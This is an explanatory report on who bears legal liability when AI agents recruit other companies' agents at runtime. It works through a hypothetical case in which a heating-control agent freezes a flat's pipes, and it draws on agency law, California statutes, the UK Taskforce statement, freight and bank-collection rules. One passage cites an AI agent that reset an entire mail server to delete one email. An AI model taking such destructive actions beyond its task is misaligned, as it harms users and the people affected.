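# Who answers for a team of AI agents that no human assembled

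## What is a team of agents that no human assembled?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a payment service or a thermostat. Agents can now pass work to each other. An agent with a task from a user can split it into parts, search for other agents that offer to do them, and send the parts out, often to agents that other companies run. The user sees a result, and all this can happen without anyone at any of the companies deciding that these particular agents would work together.

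If the team does damage, the agents cannot pay for it, because they are not persons in law and have nothing to pay with. The loss falls on the people and companies around them, and which of them must pay depends a good deal on how the team came about.

### How one agent finds others and hands them work

Agents connect to tools and to each other through two protocols, which are agreed formats for messages between programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, links an agent to tools and databases. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, links an agent to other agents. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. A team will often use both. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that an agent that receives work over A2A will call MCP servers to do it.

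Suppose an AI agent receives a request to lower a household's heating bill. This coordinating agent first splits the request into two parts, forecasting the weather and then adjusting the heating. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), lists four options for each part. The agent can do it itself, or give it to a subordinate agent whose abilities it knows fully, an outside agent that has already earned some trust, or an outside agent it has never worked with.

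The last option usually requires a search. Under A2A, a company publishes a description of its agent, called an agent card, at a fixed address on its own website. A coordinating agent that has already identified the company can find the card there, but one that has only a task to delegate needs a registry, a searchable directory of agents. Rijo (2026) points out in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that A2A defines no standard way to query a registry.

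A newer specification, Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), is meant to fill the gap. Eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft and GitHub, published a draft on June 17, 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*. An agent sends an ARD registry a query in plain language. The registry returns a ranked list of candidates, each with a relevance score from 0 to 100, according to API Evangelist. The agent then contacts the candidate directly, without going through the registry.

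Next the coordinating agent reads the cards. A card gives the agent's name, the company that provides it, where to reach it, how to log in, and a list of skills with example requests. The company that wants the work writes the card. Ghumare advises developers that other agents read the skills list when deciding where to send a task, so the examples are "closer to product copy than to documentation". Since version 1.0 a company can also sign its card cryptographically. A valid signature is evidence of who issued the card, but the agent may still not perform as advertised. Jimenez, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms*, make a similar point about the certificates that secure web addresses, and they treat how to establish trust in an unfamiliar agent as an open problem.

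The coordinating agent then chooses which agents to delegate to, and no person has to approve the choice. The protocol's backers treat this as a selling point. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) promises delegation "without a human brokering the handoff".

In a handoff, one agent passes instructions, data or a result to another. Over A2A, it starts with a message that holds text, files or structured data. The receiving agent either answers at once or opens a task with its own identifier and a status such as "working", "completed" or "failed". Two other statuses pause the work until the sender supplies more information or login credentials. The receiving agent can use these to ask for what is missing, if its developer built it to notice. At the end, it sends back its output.

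Neither agent can see the other's tools, memory, model or plan. The sender gets only a card, a task identifier and a result. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company that runs some of its own agents over A2A, report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person who asked, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it.

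MCP is already ordinary infrastructure. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported in July 2026 that developers were downloading its software kits close to half a billion times a month. By November, *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* counted about 656 million downloads in 30 days for the Python and TypeScript kits alone, and 64,935 servers in the MCP registry. (Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same package many times over.)

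A2A is younger, with its first stable version dating from March 2026. By November it had reached version 1.0.1, and 1.1 was close to release. More than 150 organisations back it, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists the big cloud platforms of Google, Amazon and Microsoft among those with built-in support. This backing doesn't show how widely A2A is used. One directory of companies that offer software interfaces, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, found 421 that publish an agent card, of which only 258 conformed to the specification.

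### A fixed team, an approved list and an open search

Runtime assembly means that, to varying degrees, software chooses a team's members during the task instead of a person choosing them beforehand.

At one end of the range, a person decides which agents are on the team. A developer writes the other agents' details straight into the program, a method called direct configuration in the A2A Protocol documentation, or a company ships a product with its own set of agents built in. The software may decide when to use each agent but cannot add one. Some of the largest uses of A2A are close to this end. Huawei uses it to connect Celia, the assistant in its operating system, with agents inside apps. App makers, such as Tencent with WeChat, join by deliberate integration.

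In the middle case, a coordinating agent picks the team from a list that a person has approved, such as a company's internal registry to which an administrator admits agents. Google sells such a registry, called Agent Registry, to businesses that want to govern what their agents can find. The team's members have all been vetted, but no person chose that combination for the task.

At the far end is open search, in which the coordinating agent looks across the internet, with no limit on who may offer an agent. Jimenez and colleagues, who divide the field more finely into five modes, call this free-form search. They add that the pool can grow during the task, because an agent found in the search may point to others. Nobody has vetted the members, or even the pool. Someone at the coordinating agent's company still decided to allow open search, and chose which registry to query and what checks,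 if any, a candidate has to pass.

Open search is also the least developed of the three. Jimenez and colleagues, whose survey leaves out ARD, found that few mechanisms can find an agent by its capabilities, and that those few use incompatible formats. Companies are building towards it anyway. Microsoft describes an "agent finder" from GitHub that lets the coding assistant Copilot discover and call tools and other agents for a task at runtime. But the standards are unsettled. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Branscombe (*The protocol proliferation problem*, 2026) that it is early and that organisations are in "a land grab" to establish their own protocols. Building a team of complete strangers is therefore technically possible in late 2026, but not yet normal.

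### The parties, and what a victim has to prove

The user gives the task. A developer builds an agent or the model inside it, and an operator runs an agent and offers it to others. One company is often both, although Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that companies offering agents largely source their models from outside. Another company runs the registry, and its ranking helps determine which agents get the work. Jennifer Marsman, an engineer at Microsoft, told InfoQ (2026) to expect many such discovery services that differ in what they index, whom they serve and how they rank. The victim may be the user or an outsider.

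A victim who has a contract with the company at fault can sue for breach of contract. A victim without a contract has to rely on tort, the law of other civil wrongs. The most common tort claim is negligence, which is harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. To prove negligence in the United States, England and other common-law countries, a claimant must show four things.

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care. A driver owes one to other people on the road, for instance, without ever having met them.
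- **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken in the same position.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was not too remote or freakish a result of it.
- **Loss.** The claimant suffered harm of a kind for which the law gives damages.

The claimant normally has to prove each of these to be more likely than not, and a claim that fails on one fails altogether.

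Some rules relax what a claimant must prove. Under strict liability, the claimant need not prove carelessness. A person hurt by a defective product, for example, may only have to show the defect and the harm it caused. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another committed, as an employer does for an employee. Gabison and Xian, writing about American law, observe that courts usually ask about reasonable care when a service causes harm and usually apply strict liability to products. Software has features of both services and products.

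### The case of Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana is going away for two weeks in winter. She asks company A's agent to cut her heating bill while she is gone, and she sets a frost limit, a temperature below which the flat must not fall. The agent splits the task, searches an open registry, and picks a forecasting agent that company B built and runs and a heating-control agent that company C built and runs. Neither Ana nor anyone on A's staff has heard of B or C.

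A's agent leaves the frost limit out of the instructions it passes on. B's agent returns a forecast that the flat will stay safely above freezing. The forecast is sound if the radiators stay on at a low setting, but B's agent does not state that assumption. C's agent receives the forecast and an instruction to save as much as possible. A's agent gives C's agent access to Ana's thermostat, and C's agent turns the heating off completely, with no check for low temperatures. The pipes freeze and burst. The water does 100,000 dollars or euros of damage to the flat of her neighbour Ben, who has no contract with Ana, A, B, C or anyone else.

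Each company can point to another.

| Company | Its agent's job | What went wrong | What the company might reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coordinating the task | Left out Ana's frost limit | Any heating agent should check for frost by itself |
| B | Forecasting | Did not state an assumption | The forecast was sound, and nobody mentioned turning the heating off |
| C | Controlling the heating | Made no low-temperature check | Nobody passed on a limit, and the forecast showed no danger |

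None of these replies is absurd. Yet if A's agent had passed on the limit, or C's had made the check, the pipes would very probably have survived, and a clear warning from B's agent might well have saved them too. Tomašev and colleagues describe a general pattern in which an agent tends to carry out any request that does not trip one of its safety filters, so a small mismatch of intent can pass along a chain of agents without any of them questioning it. If the team had been fixed, A's engineers could have tested the three agents together on a simulated cold week, but this team did not exist until Ana made her request.

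In a variant of the case, the same chain of agents handles a payment and, through a similar omission, unstated assumption and missing check, sends 100,000 of Ana's money to the wrong supplier. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Many legal systems are far more reluctant to compensate it in tort than to compensate a flooded flat. Unlike Ben, Ana has a contract she can rely on, but only with A.

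Anita Srinivasan argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that the emerging liability rules for AI agents do not fit cases like these. In her view, the rules assume that a human authorised a specific AI system to act and that someone can identify its developer. In her example, which resembles Ana's, company X's agent hands off to company Y's, which calls company Z's. No human chose this combination, and the harm comes from the interaction rather than from any single output.

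She expects several existing doctrines to be hard to apply. Product liability's special rules for makers of component parts assume that somebody chose the parts in advance. An employer's liability for its staff assumes that someone authorised the work. The rules on joint wrongdoers could apply in theory, but a court would need a record of the agents' exchanges, and most systems do not keep one. She notes that even a Californian statute that stops companies from blaming the AI's autonomy does not settle which of three companies it binds.

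The two assumptions can fail separately. If A kept the agent cards for B and C, both are easy to name, so only the first assumption fails in Ana's case. If C's agent had quietly passed its job to a fourth company's agent, the second might fail as well. The first can also fail partly. It holds for a fixed team, and with an approved list someone has at least authorised each member. Srinivasan's post is short and cites no court decisions. It makes a good case that nobody authorised the team that flooded Ben's flat, but it does not establish that someone must have authorised the team for Ben to be paid. People have long appointed representatives who then appoint others, and the law of agency already has rules for who answers when they do.

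## Does the first agent's company answer for the agents it picks?

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. The person who wants something done is the principal, and the person who agrees to do it for them is the legal agent. When a landlord asks a letting agency to find a tenant, the landlord is the principal and the agency is the legal agent. An AI agent is software, and may not be a legal agent.

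The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the main American summary of agency law. Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that courts and legislatures widely treat it as an authority, although it is not legislation. Under the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship exists when one person, the principal, shows that it wants another to act on its behalf and under its control, and the other agrees.

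### When a legal agent brings in someone else

Suppose Ana had hired a human property manager instead of using A's software, and the manager had brought in a heating engineer. If the manager had taken on the heating as part of the job and delegated it to the engineer, the engineer would be a subagent. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, the engineer would then be a legal agent of both the manager and Ana, and the manager would answer to Ana for what the engineer did.

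The engineer might instead be a second legal agent of Ana's, if Ana authorised the manager to hire people for her, as a company authorises a personnel manager to hire its staff. The manager must then choose with care but does not answer for the engineer's later mistakes. Or the engineer may be a business that sells heating repairs and is nobody's legal agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a comment in the Restatement that it is often unclear which role someone has, and that the role can change during a single job.

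A legal agent normally has no right to appoint a subagent. Kolt gives two exceptions. A legal agent may appoint one if the principal has said or done something that gives it good reason to think the principal consents, or if there is an emergency in which it cannot reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests.

A's case depends on whether Ana consented to A bringing in others. If she accepted terms of service that allowed A to use other companies' agents, A has a good case. If the terms didn't mention this, A would have to rely on implied authority, which is permission that follows from the task although nobody stated it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and pays $150 for FedEx when UPS costs $100 and the post $75. That is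 probably within the assistant's authority, because the boss set a deadline and left the method open.

Ana asked for a lower bill and did not say how to get it, so A could say the same about her. But a customer who thinks she is using one company's product has not obviously agreed to let strangers control her thermostat. The emergency exception doesn't help A, because A could have sent her a message.

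Even where section 3.15 applies, it makes the first legal agent answer only to the principal, here Ana. Ben is an outsider, so he needs a different rule to make A answer to him.

### California's rule protects the first agent from outsiders

California has such a rule in its Civil Code, but it mostly works against Ben. The code first limits when a legal agent may delegate. Section 2349, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2349* reproduces, allows it in four cases only, and not even then if the principal has forbidden it:

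- the task is purely mechanical;
- the legal agent cannot do the task itself and the subagent lawfully can;
- local custom is to delegate such tasks;
- the principal has specially authorised it.

C's agent decided what the temperature should be, whereas setting a thermostat to a given temperature might be mechanical. Open search is hardly a custom yet, though it may become one. A could argue that its own agent had no way to forecast the weather or run the heating. A's safest course is to get special authorisation from Ana in its terms of service.

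Two further sections set out the consequences of appointing a subagent. Section 2350, in force since 1872 according to Counsel Stack's *California § 2350* (2026), applies when the legal agent had no authority to employ the subagent. Section 2351, which FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) lists as current, applies when the legal agent appointed the subagent lawfully. If A is a legal agent and C is its subagent, the sections apply as follows.

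| | A had authority to appoint C | A had no authority to appoint C |
|---|---|---|
| Whom C represents | Ana, in the same way as A does | A |
| Ana's connection with C | C is her legal agent | None |
| Does A answer to Ben for what C did? | No | Possibly, as C's principal |

So A is less likely to be liable to Ben if Ana gave it permission to delegate, which she does in a document that Ben never sees. One sentence in A's terms of service could determine whether he has a claim against A for C's missing temperature check.

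Section 2351 protects A only from being held responsible for what B and C did. Under section 2343, in Justia's *Article 4. Obligations Of Agents To Third Persons* (2007), a legal agent is still responsible to outsiders for its own acts when they are "wrongful in their nature". Ben could argue that A committed such a wrong by leaving out the frost limit.

The rule could also leave Ana exposed. Under section 2330, in Justia's *Article 3. Mutual Obligations Of Principals And Third Persons* (2007), liabilities from transactions within a legal agent's authority pass to the principal. If C represents Ana, Ben might try to sue her for what C did. It would be strange if she had to pay for the pipes, since she was the only person who thought about them. Ben would have to overcome the fact that she set a frost limit, which C's agent didn't follow and didn't know existed.

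### Software cannot be a legal agent

So far, companies A and C have stood in for the manager and the engineer. But the companies' staff did nothing on the day. Software split up the task, chose C's agent and turned off the heating, and under the prevailing view software cannot be a legal agent.

A legal agent has to be a person, which includes companies and governments but not programs. Kolt quotes the Restatement's comment: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." The California code provides that "any person may be an agent" (Justia, *Article 1. Definition Of Agency*, 2010). Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents do not qualify as legal agents. He also points out that "at present" leaves room for change, and that the comment cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholars who disagreed.

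English lawyers have reached the same view more recently. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs, published a Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on July 7, 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong. The statement concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a person and cannot commit a legal wrong. The statement does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive.

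Someone can still answer for what software does, because if a program is an instrument, the law can look at the conduct of whoever used it. Desai and Riedl recount a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument.

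That case had one company and one chatbot. In Ana's case it is harder to say who "used" the software. Ana used A's agent in the everyday sense, since she gave it the task, but A looks like the better candidate because it ran the agent and only A could change how it worked. A may also have used C's agent by sending it instructions. If so, C's agent was A's instrument too, and A might have to answer for it as for its own software. But A might have used C's agent only as a passenger uses a taxi, without driving it. A court can't decide which comparison is better just by calling a program an instrument of the person who uses it.

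### Can the companies take the software's place?

The obvious way around the obstacle is to treat the companies as the legal agents and their software as what they act through. Companies are legal persons, so A could be Ana's legal agent and C could be A's subagent. Whether this works depends on consent and control.

Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents. A main reason is that software cannot consent to anything, so agency law cannot explain the relationship between a program and its user. This is convincing about software, but it does not rule out applying agency law to the companies, which can consent. C published an agent card that invited tasks from anyone, and A released a coordinating agent that sends tasks to agents it finds. Each company agreed in advance to a type of deal without knowing about the particular one, as the owner of a vending machine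 does.

What C agreed to is less clear. A company can offer a service to anyone without agreeing to act on a customer's behalf and under the customer's control. A subagent must also be the legal agent of the first principal, here Ana. A2A does not carry the identity of the person who made the request, so C may not have known that Ana existed. At most, C agreed to act for A and for whoever A might be acting for.

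Control is also a problem, because a principal must be able to assess the legal agent's work, give it instructions and end the relationship. A could instruct C's agent and stop using it, but could not see its tools, memory or plan, and could judge the work only by the result. That may still be enough, since many people appoint lawyers whose work they could not follow even if they watched it being done.

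Cheong and colleagues see a more basic problem. They argue that agency law assumes two parties, but many parties shape an AI agent's behaviour, including the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built software around it, and the user. The user cannot inspect or change most of these influences, and none of the parties alone fits the role of legal agent.

They also concede that human agency relationships often involve organisations and subagents, and that the law handles these by treating each link as a pair. A court could do the same with Ana's team and look separately at Ana and A, A and B, and A and C. The company that trained C's model would then be C's supplier, much as a toolmaker is a supplier to a builder. Separating the pairs would not change the fact that A had little control over C.

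If A and C count as principal and legal agent, Ben may have a claim. Under section 7.04 of the Restatement, as Kolt sets it out, a principal is liable to outsiders for a legal agent's wrongful conduct within its actual authority. Actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed the principal wanted. Nobody at C believed anything about Ana's flat, so a court would have to ask how a sensible heating company would have understood A's message.

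That message said to save as much as possible, and it came with a forecast that the flat would stay above freezing. A sensible company might well have concluded that A wanted the heating off. Turning it off would then be within C's authority, because A failed to pass on the frost limit. But Ben also has to prove that C was careless, and the more reasonable it was to turn the heating off, the less careless C looks. He would have to argue that C understood its instructions correctly but should still have checked that the pipes were safe, which is possible but difficult.

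The same rule protects Ana. She set a frost limit, so she never authorised anyone to let the flat freeze.

### Employers answer for employees but usually not for contractors

The best-known form of vicarious liability is an employer's. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employer answers for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. For this purpose, a legal agent counts as an employee if the principal can dictate how the agent works, not only what the work should achieve. This is much more control than ordinary agency requires.

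An independent contractor agrees to produce a result and decides how to do it. A person who hires a contractor is generally not vicariously liable for the contractor's mistakes. Gabison and Xian explain that American courts decide whether someone is an independent contractor by looking at the contract and at how much control the hirer had.

On these tests C is a contractor, because A sent it a task, got back a result, and had no say in how C's agent worked. Ben therefore cannot use employer's liability to make A pay for C's missing check. Gabison and Xian view vicarious liability more favourably, but they assume that the principal has enough control to trigger it. That may be fair where one company directs a fixed team, but when the agents are strangers found through an open search, the main difficulty is whether the principal has that control.

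Cheong and colleagues also argue that employer's liability fits software poorly, because courts decide whether an employee acted within the scope of employment by asking about human behaviour, such as whether the employee was serving a personal purpose. Drunkenness during working hours can be within the scope of employment for a sailor but not for a truck driver. This objection seems weak in Ben's case, because C's agent was doing exactly the work it had been given and had no purposes of its own. If C had been A's employee, scope would have been easy to establish.

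A more serious worry is that the control test rewards companies for giving up control. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who warns that a company could escape liability by not controlling the AI programs it operates. Open search makes this easy. If A had closely directed C's work, it would have been more likely to prevent the flood, but also more likely to have to pay for it.

Employer's liability still applies within each company. The Taskforce accepts that an employer can be liable when a human employee wrongfully causes harm while using AI, as Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. The same principle would cover an engineer at C who carelessly left out the temperature check, and an engineer at A who carelessly built an agent that drops users' limits. Ben could then sue each company for its own engineer's mistake, but neither company would be liable for the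 other's engineer under this principle.

### Some duties cannot be handed to anyone else

English and American law both recognise a few "non-delegable" duties. A person who owes one may give the work to a contractor but remains liable if the contractor does it badly.

*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) lists the examples in the Taskforce's statement. An employer must provide a safe system of work, a hospital must treat its patients safely, and someone whose operations create dangers on a road owes a duty to the people who use it. In one of the Taskforce's illustrations, an NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals) buys a diagnostic AI tool and uses it on patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it took responsibility for providing.

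The Taskforce added this analysis after consulting on a draft. Mishcon de Reya notes that, under the final version, the party with the duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. Assembling the team at runtime should make little difference under such a rule, because the patient does not have to find out whether the trust, a supplier or another AI agent chose the diagnostic agent.

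None of the existing examples of a non-delegable duty covers A, because A is not Ben's employer or his hospital and never took responsibility for him or his flat. A court could still recognise a new non-delegable duty for companies that let their agents recruit strangers.

### Ana's missing money

Ana is in a stronger position in the variant of the case where the team sends 100,000 of her money to the wrong supplier. She has a contract with A, and a purely financial loss does not necessarily defeat a claim for breach of contract.

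If B and C are subagents, A answers to Ana for both. She does not have to prove which of the three made the worst mistake. California's section 2351 does not protect A here, because it only covers claims by third persons and Ana is the principal.

Ana also has claims that do not depend on subagency. Under section 8.09 of the Restatement, a legal agent must follow its principal's lawful instructions and stay within its authority. A broke the first duty if its agent dropped a limit Ana had set on the payment, and the second if it had no permission to bring in other companies. In the second case, under section 2350, Ana would have no connection with C and could hold only A responsible.

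The main threat to her claim is the contract itself. According to Whittaker, the Taskforce holds that companies and customers are free to divide risks and limit liability by contract, and that AI poses no special difficulty. Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms already do. Consumer law restricts some of these clauses, but the restrictions vary by jurisdiction.

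A's lawyers could also write that A appoints other agents "on the customer's behalf". If a court accepted this, C would be Ana's second legal agent rather than A's subagent. A would no longer answer for C's mistakes under section 3.15, and Ana would have to pursue a company she had never heard of. The same wording could also weaken Ben's claim against A.

### Is agency law worth adapting?

Scholars mostly agree that an AI agent is not a legal agent today, but they disagree about how much of agency law is still useful.

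Cheong and colleagues are the most sceptical. A legal agent owes its principal loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and they argue that AI agents cannot reliably provide any of them. Ana's case could illustrate the last three, since A's agent did not obey the frost limit, B's did not disclose an assumption, and C's did not take care. Cheong and colleagues cite tests in which models missed more of a user's constraints as the constraints grew more complex, and an AI agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email. They add that no profession has set a standard for what a careful AI agent would do, so a court has little to measure C's agent against.

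This is a good argument against treating the software as a legal agent, but a much weaker one against treating the company as one. A human legal agent who forgets instructions is still a legal agent and has to pay for the damage. If A promised to act for Ana and used unreliable software to do it, the unreliability is evidence that A broke its duty, not that it had none. Cheong and colleagues want liability to fall on whoever can best manage the risk, but doubt that the existing employer's test will put it there. They appear to be right about A and C.

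Desai and Riedl fear that agency law would do harm if courts applied it directly. Treating software as a legal agent could lead to treating it as a legal person, and companies could then try to avoid liability by blaming the software, as Air Canada did. Desai and Riedl would instead use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve. Much of their solution relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to send requests to each other. For instance, an AI agent cannot buy blueberries from a shop unless the shop's systems accept its request. They also propose training AI agents to respect duties such as loyalty to the user.

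A thermostat that could not be set below five degrees would have prevented the flood in Ben's flat, whatever the three agents told each other, but nobody built in that limit. Every system in the chain accepted valid instructions from a program with permission to give them, and an API's permission check does not test whether an instruction is wise. Better engineering reduces the number of floods, but courts still have to decide who pays for the damage when one happens.

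Kolt takes a middle position. He uses agency law as a "lens" and does not claim that it applies directly to AI agents. He asks, for example, whether an AI subagent should report only to the AI agent that appointed it or also to the human at the start of the chain. In Ana's case, a report to her might have been enough, since she would have recognised at once that the frost limit was missing.

On liability, Kolt would look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay for it. In Ben's case, this points to A, which knew the frost limit, and to C, which could have built the temperature check. Kolt also considers a rule that holds specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones. That would help Ben against C, whose agent specialised in heating. But Kolt worries that well-funded developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave the work to companies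 with less money and less reliable products.

Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt for neglecting third parties and for underrating how well software can monitor other software. The first criticism has some merit, since agency law has always dealt with outsiders as well as principals. But Desai and Riedl are mainly concerned with outsiders who make contracts through an agent and need to know whom they are dealing with, and Ben made no contract with anyone. The second criticism holds for a fixed team, in which one company can record everything. In Ana's team, however, A could record the messages it sent and received but could not look inside C.

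Gabison and Xian offer Ben a more practical argument. They suggest that when an AI agent chooses other AI agents, the principal is more likely to be at fault for negligent supervision than for negligent selection, because it chose only the first agent and then failed to supervise it. Ben would argue that A let its coordinating agent recruit strangers and pass on incomplete instructions without adequate checks. Because A would be answering for its own negligence, Ben would not have to show that C was A's employee or subagent, or that a program can consent.

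## How does the law treat other chains picked link by link?

Customers relied on chains of strangers long before software could build them. A shopkeeper who sends a crate across the United States hands it to one haulier and may never learn which others carried it, but the law there makes the first haulier pay for any damage the later ones do. When someone pays in a cheque from a distant town, the bank chooses how to collect the money, and American law makes it liable only for its own carelessness. In most states, anyone who hires a contractor for dangerous work must also choose carefully. In 2026 the Supreme Court held that federal law does not stop accident victims from suing freight brokers for choosing a trucking company carelessly.

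Some writers on AI have applied the duty to choose carefully to AI agents. Besides negligent supervision, Gabison and Xian discuss "negligent hiring", which means taking on an agent without looking into how it works. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for harm that people and AI agents cause together, compares some cases to hiring an independent contractor. The comparisons below between company A and carriers, banks and freight brokers are new to this report, and no court has to accept them.

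### Carriers: the first company pays for the whole chain

The rule for freight is the Carmack Amendment, section 14706 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. A carrier that accepts goods must issue a receipt or bill of lading, a document that records the goods and the terms on which they travel. If a crate of glasses goes from Boston to Seattle on three companies' trucks under one bill and the glasses arrive broken, the owner can claim her actual loss from the first company or the last, even if the glasses broke on the middle truck. She does not have to find out where the damage happened. The company that pays her can recover the money, plus its reasonable costs of defending the claim, from the carrier on whose route the glasses broke.

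A's position is closest to that of a freight forwarder, a company that takes on a shipment and buys the transport from others. The statute treats a forwarder as both the first and the last carrier, so it cannot avoid liability by pointing out that it never handled the goods.

The closest equivalent to a lost crate in Ana's case is her missing 100,000. Under a rule like Carmack, A would have to repay her no matter which agent misdirected the money, and then pursue B and C itself. It seems sensible to leave that work to A, since A can keep the agent cards and messages, which Ana never sees.

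The statute would not help Ben, because it protects the person with rights under the receipt or bill of lading, and someone run over by the truck has no such rights. A legislature would have to extend the idea to outsiders, as some proposals for AI would.

A's right to recover from the others would also work less well than a carrier's, because glasses break on one truck, while all three agents contributed to the flood. A rule that charges the loss to the company on whose "route" it occurred would probably make C pay, because C's agent turned the heating off, and would excuse A for its own omission.

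Carriers can also offer a rate that limits their liability to a value the shipper has declared or agreed to in writing, if that value is reasonable. *Cargo Claim Liability of Domestic Motor Carriers and Freight Forwarders* (2025) points out that the parties can waive the Carmack rules altogether by written contract. A's lawyers would want the same freedom, and Ana is less likely than a regular shipper to read what she is agreeing to.

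The bill of lading makes the rule much easier to apply because it shows what the first carrier received and who can claim. A carrier that fails to issue one is still liable, so it gains nothing by keeping poor records. An A2A task identifier is a poor substitute because it identifies neither Ana nor Ben. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the items it studied, but those people rarely got notice, an identifier for the action or a way to challenge it. Ben has no equivalent to the bill number that the owner of the glasses can quote.

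Parts of a substitute exist. Srinivasan notes that OpenTelemetry, a project that sets formats for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording what agents do and which tools they call. But she argues that agents need verifiable identities first, because even a perfect log is little use if it cannot connect a harmful act to a company.

### Banks: the first company answers only for its own care

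Some American courts used to treat banks much as the Carmack Amendment treats carriers. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exchange National Bank of Pittsburgh v. Third National Bank of New York* (1884). Its facts look much like a failed handoff between AI agents.

A bank in Pittsburgh held eleven drafts, which are written orders to pay, addressed to "Walter M. Conger, Sec'y Newark Tea Tray Co." It understood them to be the company's debts and sent them for collection to a bank in New York, which passed them to a bank in Newark. Conger told the Newark bank's cashier that he would not accept the drafts as the company's secretary, and he accepted nearly all of them in his own name. Nobody told the Pittsburgh bank until the first draft had fallen due. By then the firm that had written the drafts was insolvent, and the Pittsburgh bank never got its money.

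The New York bank argued that it had picked a competent bank in Newark, passed the drafts on properly and owed nothing more. Courts in Massachusetts and seven other states would have agreed. They reasoned that a customer knows the bank's own staff cannot collect money in another town, so he authorises the bank to appoint someone there and takes the risk of that person's mistakes. Under the opposing "New York rule", which four other states followed, the first bank was liable for the mistakes of every bank after it.

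The Supreme Court chose the New York rule. It held that the New York bank had undertaken "to do the thing, and not merely to procure it to be done", so it answered for whomever it used. The Court also noted that the Pittsburgh bank might have no direct claim against the Newark bank, and so no remedy if the New York bank was not liable.

But the Court held that a bank could limit its liability by agreeing to take a draft only for transmission. It would then be responsible only for acting in good faith and choosing its agent with care. Banks made such agreements. In *Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway Co. v. Federal Reserve Bank*, a Utah Supreme Court case from the 1920s, a cheque for $459.99 travelled from a bank in Tomah, Wisconsin, through Milwaukee and Salt Lake City to a bank in Buhl, Idaho, which closed before the money came back. The Tomah bank's terms excluded any responsibility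 "beyond due diligence".

State legislatures helped the banks too. In *Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond v. Malloy* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a state statute under which a bank met its obligation by forwarding a cheque in the usual way. The Court held that, under the statute, the cheque's owner had authorised the first bank to employ a second, which answered to the owner directly. The owner therefore had a claim against the second bank, which he had not chosen, rather than against his own bank.

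The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted for commercial dealings, settled the matter in the first bank's favour. Under section 4-202(c), a bank is not liable for another bank's neglect, mistake or insolvency. The official comments, which appear with the section in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Responsibility for collection or return; when action timely*, confirm that this is the Massachusetts rule. New York itself now has the same provision, in the N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code's *Responsibility for Collection; When Action Seasonable*. The first bank must still use ordinary care in choosing other banks and "in giving proper instructions to them", and it cannot disclaim that duty.

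Under the 1884 test, the question for A would be whether it undertook to lower Ana's bill or only to find companies that might. Ana asked for a lower bill and expected A to deliver one, which suggests that A undertook to lower it, but A's terms of service could be written to suggest that it only agreed to find companies. If A undertook to lower the bill, it answers to Ana for B and C, much as it would if they were its subagents.

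Under the Code's rule, A would not answer for B's unstated assumption or C's missing check. But A would still have to give proper instructions, and its agent left out the frost limit. So even the rule most favorable to the first company leaves A exposed to liability. But both banking rules protect customers, and Ben is not one. At most, he could cite the Code as evidence of what ordinary care in delegating involves.

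The law can safely hold a bank responsible for so little partly because every other bank in the chain has its own duties. The Code normally gives each bank until midnight of the next banking day to send a cheque on, and requires it to report a loss or delay within a reasonable time after discovering it. When a cheque goes missing, the customer can usually work out which bank was handling it. The companies behind agents in an open registry share no such duties.

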